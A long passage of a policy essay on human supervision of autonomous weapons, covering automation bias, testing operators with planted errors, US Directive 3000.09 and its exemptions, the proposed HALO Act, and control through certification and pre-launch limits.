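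This benefit is limited. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when a machine was less reliable, but still caught fewer than people doing the task manually. Fake dives could also distract the operator from a real one, so the software should remove them whenever a real dive begins.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes how to measure the bias by counting how often wrong advice from a machine makes people abandon an initially correct judgment. A weapons test could adapt this by counting how often operators fail to veto planted errors. It should also count false vetoes, because otherwise an operator who stopped every attack would get a perfect score.

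A convincing test needs more planted errors than an army might expect. If an operator catches all of 29 planted errors, a reviewer can be about 95% confident that the operator's true detection rate is above 90% for errors of that kind. With three planted errors in each four-hour shift, one operator would need about ten shifts to see 29. Collecting 29 from the fourth hour alone would take nearly forty shifts. A reviewer could pool results from many operators to save time, but the average might hide a few who perform badly.

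### Whether the remedies give false assurance

An army could pass all these tests and still be wrong to trust its supervisors. Test writers can plant only errors they have thought of, and the worst failures may be ones nobody expected. They might also choose easy errors, such as the weapon diving at an obvious hospital, so that the weapon passes. AutoPractices warns that staff may follow legal and ethical checklists merely to get a system delivered.

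Independent auditors could choose the planted errors and keep them secret from the operators and the manufacturer. The tests should include cases in which the console's label and map are both wrong, because otherwise a supervisor who checks one against the other would look more useful than they are. Auditors also need the power to keep a weapon out of service, which AutoPractices lists as a possible outcome of testing.

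The results should also limit how much a commander relies on the veto. After 29 successes in 29 tests, the commander could reasonably assume that supervisors catch 90% of similar errors, but not all of them. For an unfamiliar error, it is safer to assume that they may catch none. If the attack would be unlawful on that assumption, the good test score should not make it acceptable.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a commander under pressure may remember that the supervisors passed and forget the test conditions. But the same commander could be overconfident about untested supervisors, and a test at least gives auditors a chance to discover the problem before an attack. The risk of false assurance is a weak reason not to test supervisors, though it is a strong reason not to use a weapon in more dangerous places just because they passed.

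### Whether approval is too slow or becomes routine

When a missile is approaching a ship, approving every shot would often take too long, so Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow the operator to veto shots instead. Loitering munitions can usually wait for approval, but a radar crew may switch off and drive away before the operator answers, or jamming may block the answer. An army might accept losing these targets over a town with a civilian airfield, but not in a battle where the radars are guiding missiles at its aircraft.

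Routine is harder to deal with. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can waste time and "become ceremonial", or even make people more attached to a mistaken initial view. This is a caution rather than an experimental result, but the same could plausibly happen at a weapons console.

The interface could make it harder for the operator to press the key out of routine by showing the camera picture first, asking what is there, and revealing the label "air-defence radar" only after the answer. This might help with the airfield, but people do not always stick to their first judgment. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents also answered before seeing any advice, and many still changed their answers. The extra question also takes time, so it is better suited to a munition that can circle than to one already diving.

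Planted errors would show whether approval had become a formality. If operators approved four out of ten planted civilian targets, the army would know that its approval step was stopping only 60% of such errors. It could shorten shifts, rotate crews, change the display or send operators fewer requests, and test again. If none of this worked, the army would have to stop treating approval as an adequate safeguard for that use.

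## The US standard of appropriate human judgment

Directive 3000.09 already sets some design requirements for US autonomous weapons, including realistic testing and readable consoles, but it does not require anyone to watch a weapon once it is running. Defenders of the directive think this is right because people can exercise judgment before they launch the weapon. If so, evidence that supervisors miss errors does little to weaken the directive's general standard, though it matters more for the parts that rely on an operator.

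### What the directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012 and made only administrative changes to it in 2017. The revised directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), keeps the central requirement that the design of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must allow the people who command and operate it to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

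The requirement is only that a weapon "allow" judgment, so a weapon can meet it even if nobody exercises that judgment. It covers both commanders and operators, and it doesn't specify when they must exercise their judgment. A commander who decides where the munitions may search a day before they are used could satisfy it just as well as an operator who watches them in use. A separate rule requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

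The directive's testing rules require the armed services to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and to retest it after software changes. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the console easily, including which actions they need to take and which the machine will take. The services must certify that operators' training prepares them to exercise appropriate judgment.

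The directive bears on attention where it lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of weapon failure, and tells the services to minimise failures. But it defines minimising them as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It sets no maximum shift length, no limit on weapons per operator and no detection rate that supervisors must achieve.

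Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development and another before the services field them. Three senior officials must approve the weapon each time. Before development, they check that the design keeps attacks within the intended time and area and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. Before fielding, they check that tests have shown that the weapon, its console and its crew's training allow appropriate judgment.

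The six loitering munitions would need this review because they are autonomous. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of target, such as one model of radar, does not count as a specific target group. Good reviewers would ask what else sends out a similar signal and might discover the problem with civilian airfields, but they would not have to insist on a supervisor.

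The 2023 revision changed several details:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Supervised defences exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed sites and vehicles, if they do not select people as targets | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles, and networked defences; equipment targets only |
| Lost radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No equivalent rule |
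| Waiver of senior review for urgent need | Excludes the legal review | No stated exclusion |

The last two changes matter less than they appear to. A weapon designed to choose its own targets whenever the enemy jammed its link would count as autonomous and would normally need senior review. A separate part of the directive, which the waiver does not cover, also requires the services to arrange legal reviews.

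Outsiders cannot easily tell how demanding senior review is. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through the review. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. The lack of known reviews might mean that the process discouraged risky proposals, or that the services found ways to avoid it. Congress has since addressed waivers in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, and the Institute for Law & AI lists that provision among the act's notable parts.

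### Why defenders do not insist on a supervisor

Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop." The revision did not add it.

In an August 2018 working paper for the UN expert group, the US government treated "appropriate" as a deliberately flexible word, because the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a weapon. Just Security reports that the US mission to the United Nations made a similar point in 2016.

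The working paper also distinguished judgment from control. An operator could control every part of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgment, pressing a button by reflex whenever the machine recommended a strike. A commander could also use automation to carry out a judgment more accurately than a person could by hand.

Article 36 had used nearly the same button example to argue that the person pressing the button must understand the attack, whereas the US government used it to argue that control over the weapon is the wrong thing to measure. Both agree that an inattentive person at a console adds little, but Article 36 wants that person to make a real decision, while the US government is willing to accept a decision made elsewhere.

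In the US view, a commander exercises judgment by choosing the weapon, the type of target, the place and the time. In the airfield case, the commander chose a poor search area, but the weapon's design allowed the commander to choose a better one, whether or not the operator was still alert in the fourth hour.

Lena Trabucco, a researcher in international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, makes a related argument using a hypothetical strike. A drone asks its operators to approve an attack on a vehicle that will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. It attacks while they are still deliberating, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks people would focus too narrowly on whether the operators had control, and that they should also ask about the developers and the planner who gave the drone authority to strike in remote areas.

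Trabucco accepts the evidence about supervisors. She expects them to struggle to keep up with fast weapons and to stay vigilant over slow ones, and she doubts that supervision alone amounts to meaningful human control. She therefore argues for paying more attention to earlier decisions. Defending the US standard this way doesn't require disputing the research on vigilance.

However, an earlier judgment can go out of date. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm that a brigade sends against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes before. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one at a time, or whether the original choice of target still covers what they find. An alert supervisor could notice the change. Without one, the weapon has to detect that the situation no longer matches the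 commander's decision. The directive's rule about stopping or asking for input works only if the weapon can do this.

### Where Scharre and Horowitz differ from official policy

Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, and Horowitz ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision. In 2015, when neither held those jobs, they wrote a primer on meaningful human control. They proposed that people should make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons, have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have weapons and training good enough to give them effective control. All of this could happen before launch, which fits the directive, but they were trying to give a useful meaning to "meaningful human control", a phrase the US government has resisted.

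Scharre's argument also supports more supervision than the directive requires. His worry that one flaw could spread through a whole fleet is a reason to keep someone who can halt the weapons after the first mistake, even if that person was too slow to prevent it. The directive lets the Pentagon field a weapon without such a person if the senior officials approve. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre was also more open than the US government to a ban limited to autonomous weapons that target people. The government has opposed binding new rules, including at the Review Conference in November 2026.

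As an official, Horowitz defended the policy, telling the news site Breaking Defense that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. The directive requires the services to certify training, but it doesn't require them to show that trained operators reject bad recommendations. His experiment with Kahn gives a reason to ask for more, since operators could finish certified training with only a little knowledge of AI, and that level of knowledge seems to make people more willing to defer to it.

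### The exemption for supervised defences

The 2023 directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review. An operator must supervise them, and they must target equipment, not people. They must also be defending staffed bases or crewed ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which arrive very quickly or in large numbers. Phalanx and C-RAM fit this description when they fire at incoming missiles and rockets.

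The exemption depends on a supervisor being able to stop the gun. Otherwise, the gun would need senior review even if it guarded the same base against the same rockets. In effect, a design that lets a supervisor end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" takes the place of the review.

But these supervisors have an unusually poor chance of stopping a mistake. C-RAM's operator reportedly has half a second to intervene. Intervening is even harder during a saturation attack, because the operator must judge many objects at once. The probability of stopping an attack in time, *s* in the earlier formula for wrongful attacks, would be close to zero.

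On a quiet night, a supervisor may be less attentive despite having more time. The exemption does not limit how long a crew can leave a weapon in automatic mode. After watching an empty sky for six hours, a supervisor could easily fail to notice that the software has misclassified a friendly helicopter.

Evidence that supervisors fail weakens the exemption from review but not the general standard. If reviewers approve a weapon because its targets and search area make it safe enough without a supervisor, they have not relied on anyone's vigilance. But an exempt weapon avoids the review partly because it has a supervisor. If the supervisor can rarely stop a mistake, the directive needs another reason to exempt the weapon.

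The services must still test an exempt weapon, train its operators and arrange a legal review, and the Pentagon must document why the weapon qualifies. The exemption removes only the requirement for senior officials outside the service to check the results. Those officials would be well placed to ask how many planted errors the crew had stopped.

The directive's definition of supervision also permits some damage, so a weapon may meet it even if its supervisor can stop only the second mistaken shot. If C-RAM fires a burst at a flock of birds over empty ground, the operator can switch it off before it does serious harm, but a missile battery's first shot at a friendly aircraft may already do unacceptable damage.

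The best defence of the exemption is that the weapons have limited range and targets, and their crews are well rehearsed. Phalanx fires at things within a mile or two of the ship, and an incoming missile has nobody on board. The crew can practise the same few situations and switch to automatic mode only when it expects an attack, so the watch may be short. Waiting for another review could also leave people unprotected.

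This is a good reason to exempt a gun that shoots at missiles, but it would be nearly as good if the gun had no supervisor. It also doesn't justify everything the exemption covers. "Local defense" sets no maximum range, and "materiel" includes crewed aircraft, such as the two friendly ones that the Patriot shot down in 2003. A long-range missile battery guarding a base could seemingly qualify, although a mistake by its crew could be far more serious than a mistake by C-RAM's.

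The 2023 revision made the exemption harder to defend. It extended the exemption to networked defences, in which the weapon can be somewhere other than the base it protects, and to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. According to Breaking Defense, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn thinks the second addition made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The robot's weapon could skip senior review if it had a supervisor and defended the robot by attacking only equipment. The argument that delay could kill the crew doesn't apply when the vehicle has no crew.

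The Pentagon could write a better exemption by basing it on the features that make these weapons relatively safe. The exemption could cover only defences against incoming munitions, exclude targets that might carry people, and limit the time in automatic mode. A crew would still have good reason to keep someone at the controls, but the exemption would not depend on that person catching mistakes.

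Automation bias raises a similar problem for semi-autonomous weapons, which are also exempt from senior review if they have no autonomous mode. A weapon qualifies as semi-autonomous only if its operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. Suppose a weapon's munitions could attack only with an operator's approval, and the operator approved 200 targets in a row without looking. The weapon would still formally qualify, and so avoid senior review, even though the operator was not really deciding which targets to select.

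### Does "appropriate" set a minimum?

Critics of the directive object mainly that "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human judgment. Just Security notes that the phrase has no formal or agreed definition. If the Pentagon decided that a weapon needed no human judgment after launch, critics could call the decision unwise, but they would struggle to show that it broke the rule. The same department decides how much judgment is appropriate and whether it wants the weapon, mostly in private.

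Defenders reply that any fixed minimum would probably be too strict for some weapons and too lax for others. A five-second minimum for human decisions would make a ship's last-ditch missile defence useless but would be too short for loitering munitions. Requiring a constant radio link might be reasonable over a town but impossible for a weapon hunting submarines underwater.

That is a strong objection to a single minimum for all weapons, but the Pentagon could set a different minimum for each kind. The directive takes a step in this direction for machines by making one under secretary responsible for overseeing research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. It has no similar provision for human supervisors.

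The Pentagon could ask each programme to state whether its weapon would be acceptable if nobody supervised it. For weapons that would not be, reviewers could require a minimum rate of successful vetoes, measured under realistic conditions, perhaps as part of the kind of certification Cummings proposes. Supervisors of the other weapons would not have to meet a minimum. "Appropriate" could still mean different things for different weapons, but somebody would have to define it in writing for each one.

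### The 2026 update

In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says yearly reviews are to follow. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the US standard.

The memorandum's stated aims give little reason to expect stricter rules on supervision. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the update is supposed to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. A weapon could meet that aim by staying within its orders, even if nobody was watching it. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes an earlier Pentagon order that required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models and implied that the department would reconsider its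 previous restraints.

Senator Gallego's office published six questions for the defence secretary, with answers due by 26 June. One asked how the updated directive would prevent autonomous or AI-enabled systems from harming US troops by friendly fire. The Pentagon could hardly answer by pointing only to the presence of an operator, because operators were supervising the Patriot systems that shot down friendly aircraft.

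### The HALO Act

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act, S. 4697), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, would set a stricter standard. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. A designated commander would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force" for each engagement or class of engagements.

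The bill assigns "control" to a commander who is unlikely to be at the console, although the word sounds stricter than the directive's "judgment". This designated commander is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. For the six munitions, that might be a general responsible for thousands of troops. The general could set limits for a whole class of attacks and remain accountable for them, but could hardly watch each munition dive at its target.

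The bill therefore relies heavily on limits. A weapon would have to complete its attacks within a designated time and area and against a designated set of targets. It could not expand its limits without explicit human authorisation. If it could not stay within them, it would have to stop the engagement until people had reassessed it. The munition in the airfield attack stayed within its limits, so these rules would have helped prevent the attack only if the commander had excluded the district from the search area.

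Under the bill, operators would also receive real-time or near-real-time feedback on the weapon's status, including the quality of the data it was using. The amber mark that warns of a weak radar match is one example. The bill would help put that mark on the screen, but it would not ensure that a supervisor noticed it after three and a half uneventful hours.

The bill's testing rules are the part closest to the research on supervisors. Tests "may include" checks that operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject the machine's suggestions, so the Pentagon could leave these checks out. Changing "may" to "must" would do more to counter automation bias than giving the general a stronger title. The bill would also require twice-yearly reports to Congress, including an assessment of how effective human oversight had been in significant operations. Those reports could provide some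 of the field evidence that the debate lacks.

The bill would bring back a version of the 2012 rule on lost communications and extend it to autonomous weapons. If an uncrewed weapon lost its link, it could select and attack only targets, or types of targets, that an authorised operator had "previously selected". This could be a strong safeguard against jamming, but the wording can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, the six munitions would have to stop attacking because nobody had selected any individual radar. On a looser reading, they could continue without a supervisor if an operator had selected that type of radar before launch.

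The HALO Act would narrow the exemption for supervised defences. A weapon defending a crewed base or vehicle would need advance review if it covered a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure. The review would have to certify that the weapon could tell military targets from civilians. Testing the weapon itself makes sense if its supervisor has too little time. But the change would not apply to weapons defending uncrewed vehicles, so the armed robot dog could still avoid review in a city.

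Another exception covers defences against incoming munitions when there is no time to authorise each shot. It would lift most of the bill's requirements, but not testing, as long as death or serious injury was not a reasonably foreseeable result. That condition fits the best argument for the current exemption much more closely than the directive does. The drafting needs work, because one item on the list reads only "unmanned aircraft systems", which presumably means defences against drones but could be read literally as exempting the drones themselves.

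The Senate referred the HALO Act to its Armed Services Committee on 8 June. The committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill two days later, but the Arms Control Association reports that the draft's rules on autonomous weapons largely follow a different bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. In July, three House members from both parties introduced another bill, which Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes as an attempt to ensure that humans make the final decision when the US military uses lethal force.

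The committee's draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would write the directive's review process into law. It would also require weapons to allow supervision by human operators and to include ways to intervene or stop an attack. This would apply even to weapons that the directive would let run without a supervisor. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. The same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

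## Control through limits set before launch

The Senate committee's draft would require realistic testing as well as supervision. Someone who doubts that supervisors catch many mistakes might rely instead on the testing and on the limits a commander sets before launch. On this view, control should come mainly from engineers, testers and commanders, who make more important decisions than the operator at the console and make them earlier, with more time to think.

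### Cummings's case for certification

Cummings prefers control through decisions made in advance partly because people choose targets badly in a hurry. Her main example is the 1994 shootdown over northern Iraq, where American fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone to protect the Kurds. On 14 April, two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish commanders and Kurdish personnel across the zone. A controller aboard an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other aircraft, had given the helicopters permission to enter. Another controller on the same plane was in contact with the F-15 pilots but had not received this information. The pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters and fired.

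In her *Technology and Society* article, Cummings uses the case to illustrate what happens when a possible threat is moving and people have little time. She cites research in which combatants under time pressure failed to weigh all the relevant information.

The accident is imperfect evidence for moving control earlier, though. Someone on the radar plane had information that would have saved the helicopters, but it never reached the fighter pilots. Unless an autonomous weapon patrolling the zone could tell a Black Hawk from a Hind better than the pilots did, it would have needed the same information, and a list of protected flights would have helped only if someone had added the helicopters to it.

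Cummings distinguishes between fixed targets and moving or unexpected ones. A team chooses a fixed target, such as a building or a bridge, over days or weeks, and a senior official approves it after consulting lawyers. The pilot then mostly has to get the weapon to the right point in the sky. Cummings argues that a Tomahawk cruise missile does this more accurately than a pilot, who may be tired or under fire, so human control matters most when the official approves the target. Moving targets are harder because software has to recognise them in unfamiliar conditions. She gives the example of image-recognition software that misidentified vehicles in positions that are rare on a road but common on a battlefield, such as a school bus on its side.

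Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" in place of meaningful human control. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate under stated conditions. The manufacturer and the armed service buying the weapon would certify that it identifies and attacks such targets better than people would in similar circumstances, follows the rules of engagement when something unexpected happens, and resists hacking. Both would have to meet international standards that do not yet exist. She would also end the indemnity that protects US manufacturers when their weapons cause battlefield accidents. She thinks armed forces would be obliged to use a weapon that proved better than people.

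Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, renews the proposal, arguing that weapons move too fast for people to oversee them meaningfully. She still opposes a general ban on AI in weapons, but in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* she would keep generative AI out of weapons until researchers can predict when it will produce false output. The error rates she cites there come from GPT-4 and other models that are now old. However, a model that makes fewer errors can still fail her condition, because its errors can still be unpredictable.

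### Control with nobody watching

Wood (2026) argues that people can control a weapon they can neither watch nor recall. To do so, someone must decide on each deployment, limit what the weapon can do, and know it well enough to foresee roughly what will happen. Wood borrows a distinction between the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries out its rules, and the "policy loop", in which people set them. People must be in the policy loop for control to be meaningful.

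Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or launch it at night when farmers are unlikely to be working. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before an attack, or load a list of markings that the weapon must not strike. Hardware also sets limits, since a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. None of these limits requires anyone to stay alert during the flight.

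The argument has conditions. Wood assumes that commanders act in good faith and rules out weapons that keep learning after launch.

Wood also contrasts a commander who uses a weapon to extend their own will with an analyst who hands theirs over to a program by approving whatever targets it recommends. By this reasoning, people may have more control over an unsupervised weapon with tight limits than over one that waits for approval from someone who doesn't check the targets.

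That seems right, but Wood's standard for control is easy to meet. Wood says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over it, even though they are using it criminally. If so, a commander can have control even when civilians are not safe. Wood accepts that law and ethics may forbid a particular use for other reasons. The account is more demanding in requiring that the commander be able to foresee the results.

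### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set a stricter test, based on the same account of moral responsibility that Schwarz uses. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because a person may lack information or be psychologically unable to respond properly in the circumstances. An operator in the fourth hour of a watch could fail for either reason. They propose two necessary conditions:

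- **Tracking:** The system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a tank's crew surrenders, for example, the reason for attacking has gone and the system should not attack.
- **Tracing:** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, in its design or use, who properly understands the system and the moral issues.

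According to Wood, they conclude that autonomous weapons will probably fail the tracking condition, because such weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to everything that matters morally. Wood replies with the example of an office thermostat. A visiting colleague with a medical condition needs a warmer room, but the owner forgets to change the setting. The thermostat does not respond to the owner's moral reason for wanting more heat, yet the owner still controls it.

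This example shows that we ordinarily speak of control even where there is no tracking, but the colleague in it is still cold. With a weapon, it matters whether the commander's reasons for attacking still hold when it strikes. A simple weapon can meet this requirement indirectly if it is limited to places and times in which those reasons are unlikely to change. For example, a munition that hunts warships for twenty minutes over empty sea does not need to understand why warships are lawful targets.

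Tracing can fail even when people make every decision, as the 1994 shootdown shows. Knowledge was split between one controller, who knew about the helicopters, and the pilots, who knew they were about to fire. Afterwards, a court martial acquitted one officer, and ten others received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998), testimony from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

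The airfield attack could have a similar explanation. The engineers may have known that some civilian radars resemble the stored signature, without knowing where the army would use the munitions. The commander may have known about the airfield without seeing the engineers' test results. The tracing condition would have required somebody to connect the two facts.

### Control over the whole life cycle

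Control can be treated as something that people exercise throughout a weapon's life. Boulanin and colleagues list six phases that the UN expert group identified in 2018: early study, research and development, acquisition and testing, deployment (which includes training and mission planning), use, and review after use. Trabucco's Modern War Institute article focuses on design, operational planning and the attack itself.

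Trabucco points out that people usually discuss the number of people involved in an autonomous weapon as a problem for assigning blame, but it also creates more opportunities for control. In the case of the radar-hunting munitions, testers could list every civilian radar that matches the signature. Trainers could teach the list to planners, who could exclude the airfield from the search area. After each mission, reviewers could add to the list any new radar that had caused a false match.

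However, Boulanin and colleagues warn against treating all phases as equally important. Control during design cannot replace control at the point of use, because the lawfulness of an attack depends on its circumstances. They recommend starting with what the user needs in a specific attack and working backwards to the design. The user must be reasonably certain about the weapon's effects in that environment and must exercise real judgment over the use of force. Whether the user can stay reasonably certain depends heavily on how long the weapon operates.

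### The same munition for 20 minutes and for 24 hours

Suppose a munition carries four small warheads that it can drop on separate targets. It may attack only armoured vehicles inside a square of farmland two kilometres on each side. The commander expects enemy armoured vehicles to come out of the woods there. As in Wood's example, the munition cannot tell armoured vehicles from bulldozers. A survey drone has just found no civilians or heavy machinery in the square.

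The commander launches the munition for 20 minutes on Monday and, after an equally good survey, for 24 hours on Tuesday. Nobody supervises either flight. Both times, the commander decides deliberately, sets the same limits on area and target type, and has the same knowledge at launch.

That knowledge is much more likely to stay accurate on Monday. A bulldozer travelling at 9 kilometres an hour can cover 3 kilometres in 20 minutes. The commander could survey everything within 3 kilometres of the square, about 56 square kilometres in all, and so rule out a bulldozer arriving under its own power. In 24 hours, a bulldozer could arrive from more than 200 kilometres away.

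Now suppose the commander surveys only the square, and that bulldozers enter it at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one enters within t hours is

1 − e^(−t/10)

which is about 3% for 20 minutes and 91% for 24 hours. The table shows how other limits would change the risk. It assumes that the number of bulldozers entering is proportional to the length of the square's boundary, and that an added camera would let the munition reject nine bulldozers in ten.

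| Mission | Bulldozers it could mistake for targets, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2.4 | 91% |
| 24 hours, square 500 metres on each side | 0.6 | 45% |
| 24 hours, added camera | 0.24 | 21% |
| 24 hours, smaller square and camera | 0.06 | 6% |
| 20 minutes | 0.03 | 3% |

**Time.** A shorter flight is the most direct remedy, because it ends before most of the commander's knowledge goes out of date. Covering the whole day would take 72 flights of 20 minutes, and bulldozers could still arrive during any of them, but the next survey would reveal each one within 20 minutes rather than leave it in danger for hours. A commander who has to authorise 72 flights a day may also stop studying the surveys, much as an operator may approve targets without looking, so short flights work best if the army needs only a few of them.

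Choosing a better area for the munition to operate in helps more than making the area smaller. If the army can confine the munition to a fenced military depot, a 24-hour flight there might be safer than a 20-minute flight over farmland. Boulanin and colleagues discuss using barriers, warnings and exclusion zones to keep civilians out, but acknowledge that this is difficult in populated areas.

**Target type.** The camera makes the weapon less likely to mistake a bulldozer for a tank, at least in clear weather. It does not protect evacuees who stop beside a real tank. The weapon might also mistake an armoured ambulance, which the law protects, for a combat vehicle.

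**Number of attacks.** Allowing only one attack caps the damage, though it does not make that attack more likely to be correct. The first strike may also change the scene, as rescuers drive into the square or survivors try to surrender. If the munition has to stop after that strike, the commander must look again before authorising another.

A smaller square and a camera reduce the 24-hour flight's risk to bulldozers to nearly that of the 20-minute flight. But the commander still cannot know at launch what else will change during the longer flight. By the twentieth hour, friendly troops may have captured the square or a ceasefire may have begun. Only a shorter flight or some way to recall the munition would deal with these changes.

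Boulanin and colleagues therefore think the law seems to require human supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings. But a 24-hour flight is particularly hard to supervise vigilantly. They quote the commander of the Patriot systems in 2003, who asked how to keep people vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### What the tests can miss

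Certification and limits both depend on knowing how the weapon fails. The 24-hour flight looks manageable only because testers discovered the problem with bulldozers. If they had tested the munition only in a desert, the commander would have had no reason to think about construction machinery.

Cummings's own research on self-driving cars shows how much tests can miss. Cummings sorts crashes in California in 2023 into four groups. In half of the crashes, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, possibly because the self-driving car had braked for an obstacle that did not exist. In a third, the self-driving car responded badly to someone else's unexpected action. These two problems emerged on real roads. Developers had anticipated only the other two, missed objects and planning mistakes, which accounted for the remaining 17% of crashes.

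These figures probably overstate how poorly the developers predicted failures. Human drivers are also hit from behind in about 30% of their crashes, so imaginary obstacles cannot explain all of the first group. Engineers had presumably also worked hardest to prevent the failures they expected. Still, unexpected actions by others are probably more common in war than in traffic.

Cummings wants governments to build physical test ranges, because she thinks simulation alone may never reveal some failures. Testing would also require many trials. If a weapon makes no mistakes in n independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that it makes mistakes less often than soldiers who get 0.3% of attacks wrong, they would need about 1,000 tests without a mistake. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the tests, and testers would also have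 to measure the soldiers' error rate.

Test results become less reliable as enemies learn to deceive the weapon. An army that captures one of the munitions can work out what triggers it and place decoys beside a clinic. Boulanin and colleagues note that an intelligent adversary can easily trick autonomous systems. Short flights also help with this problem, because the enemy has less time to respond in 20 minutes than in 24 hours.

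Certificates could expire, and armies could suspend them after an unexplained mistake, which would require honest reports from the field. Cummings credits shared accident reports with helping commercial aviation solve its problems with automation in the 1990s. She says that self-driving car companies, however, do not share what they learn, and that armed forces are reluctant to disclose failures. Without such reports, a certificate might remain valid long after the enemy had found a way to exploit the weapon.

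### Biased certifiers and commanders

People who make decisions before launch can be biased too. A manufacturer wants to sell the weapon, and the service that ordered it wants to use it. A commander who badly wants to destroy the tanks may be too optimistic about who else could enter the square. Cummings reports that the US government has significantly reduced its workforce for testing and evaluating AI.

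Commanders can also hand over their judgment to software before launch. Wood contrasts autonomous weapons with software that recommends targets, but an army may use both. If a planning program proposes the square, the 24-hour duration and the target settings, and the commander accepts them without checking, the commander is still formally in the policy loop. But automation bias now affects the commander's planning instead of an operator's decisions at the console.

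Wood's assumption of good faith doesn't remove this problem, because a commander can intend to follow the law and still accept a bad plan. Wood argues that rules are pointless if people mean to ignore them, but rules are also for well-meaning people in a hurry, who might need a fixed maximum flight time more than the freedom to choose one.

The argument for deciding in advance is that people are better suited to setting limits than to supervising the weapon. Planners do not have to notice a rare signal and react within seconds. They can take a break, ask a colleague and compare the search area with a second map. They can still fail, as they did in the review before the Chinese embassy bombing. An army could test its planners, as it tests supervisors, by giving them exercises in which the proposed search area contains a civilian airfield and counting how often they exclude the airfield.

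### Supervision as a backup

An army can set the limits as if nobody will supervise the weapon, and still assign a supervisor. Engineers call a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use a "safety case". Here the safety case would assume that the supervisor never stops a mistake. In the earlier formula, the chance of a successful veto would be zero, so the expected number of wrongful attacks would be N × e.

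If the result was acceptable, the army could use the weapon and add a supervisor as an extra safeguard. The 20-minute flight might pass this test. The 24-hour flight over farmland would probably fail, and assigning an operator to watch it would not change the result. A commander therefore could not justify sending a weapon over a town on the grounds that an exhausted operator was monitoring it.

Boulanin and colleagues support part of this approach. They say that in most situations a human supervisor "cannot be the only safeguard", and recommend technical measures such as automatic deactivation. But they also think many attacks need supervision to be lawful. A safety case that assumes supervision does not reduce risk would rule out some missions that a well-rested crew could make acceptable.

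An army that paid for proper supervision could ask for credit for it. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely: one for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer. If each of the six radar-hunting munitions counts as one vehicle with one payload, the formula gives 13 people, whereas the example had one person. Even 13 people should get credit only for the kinds of error they have caught in tests.

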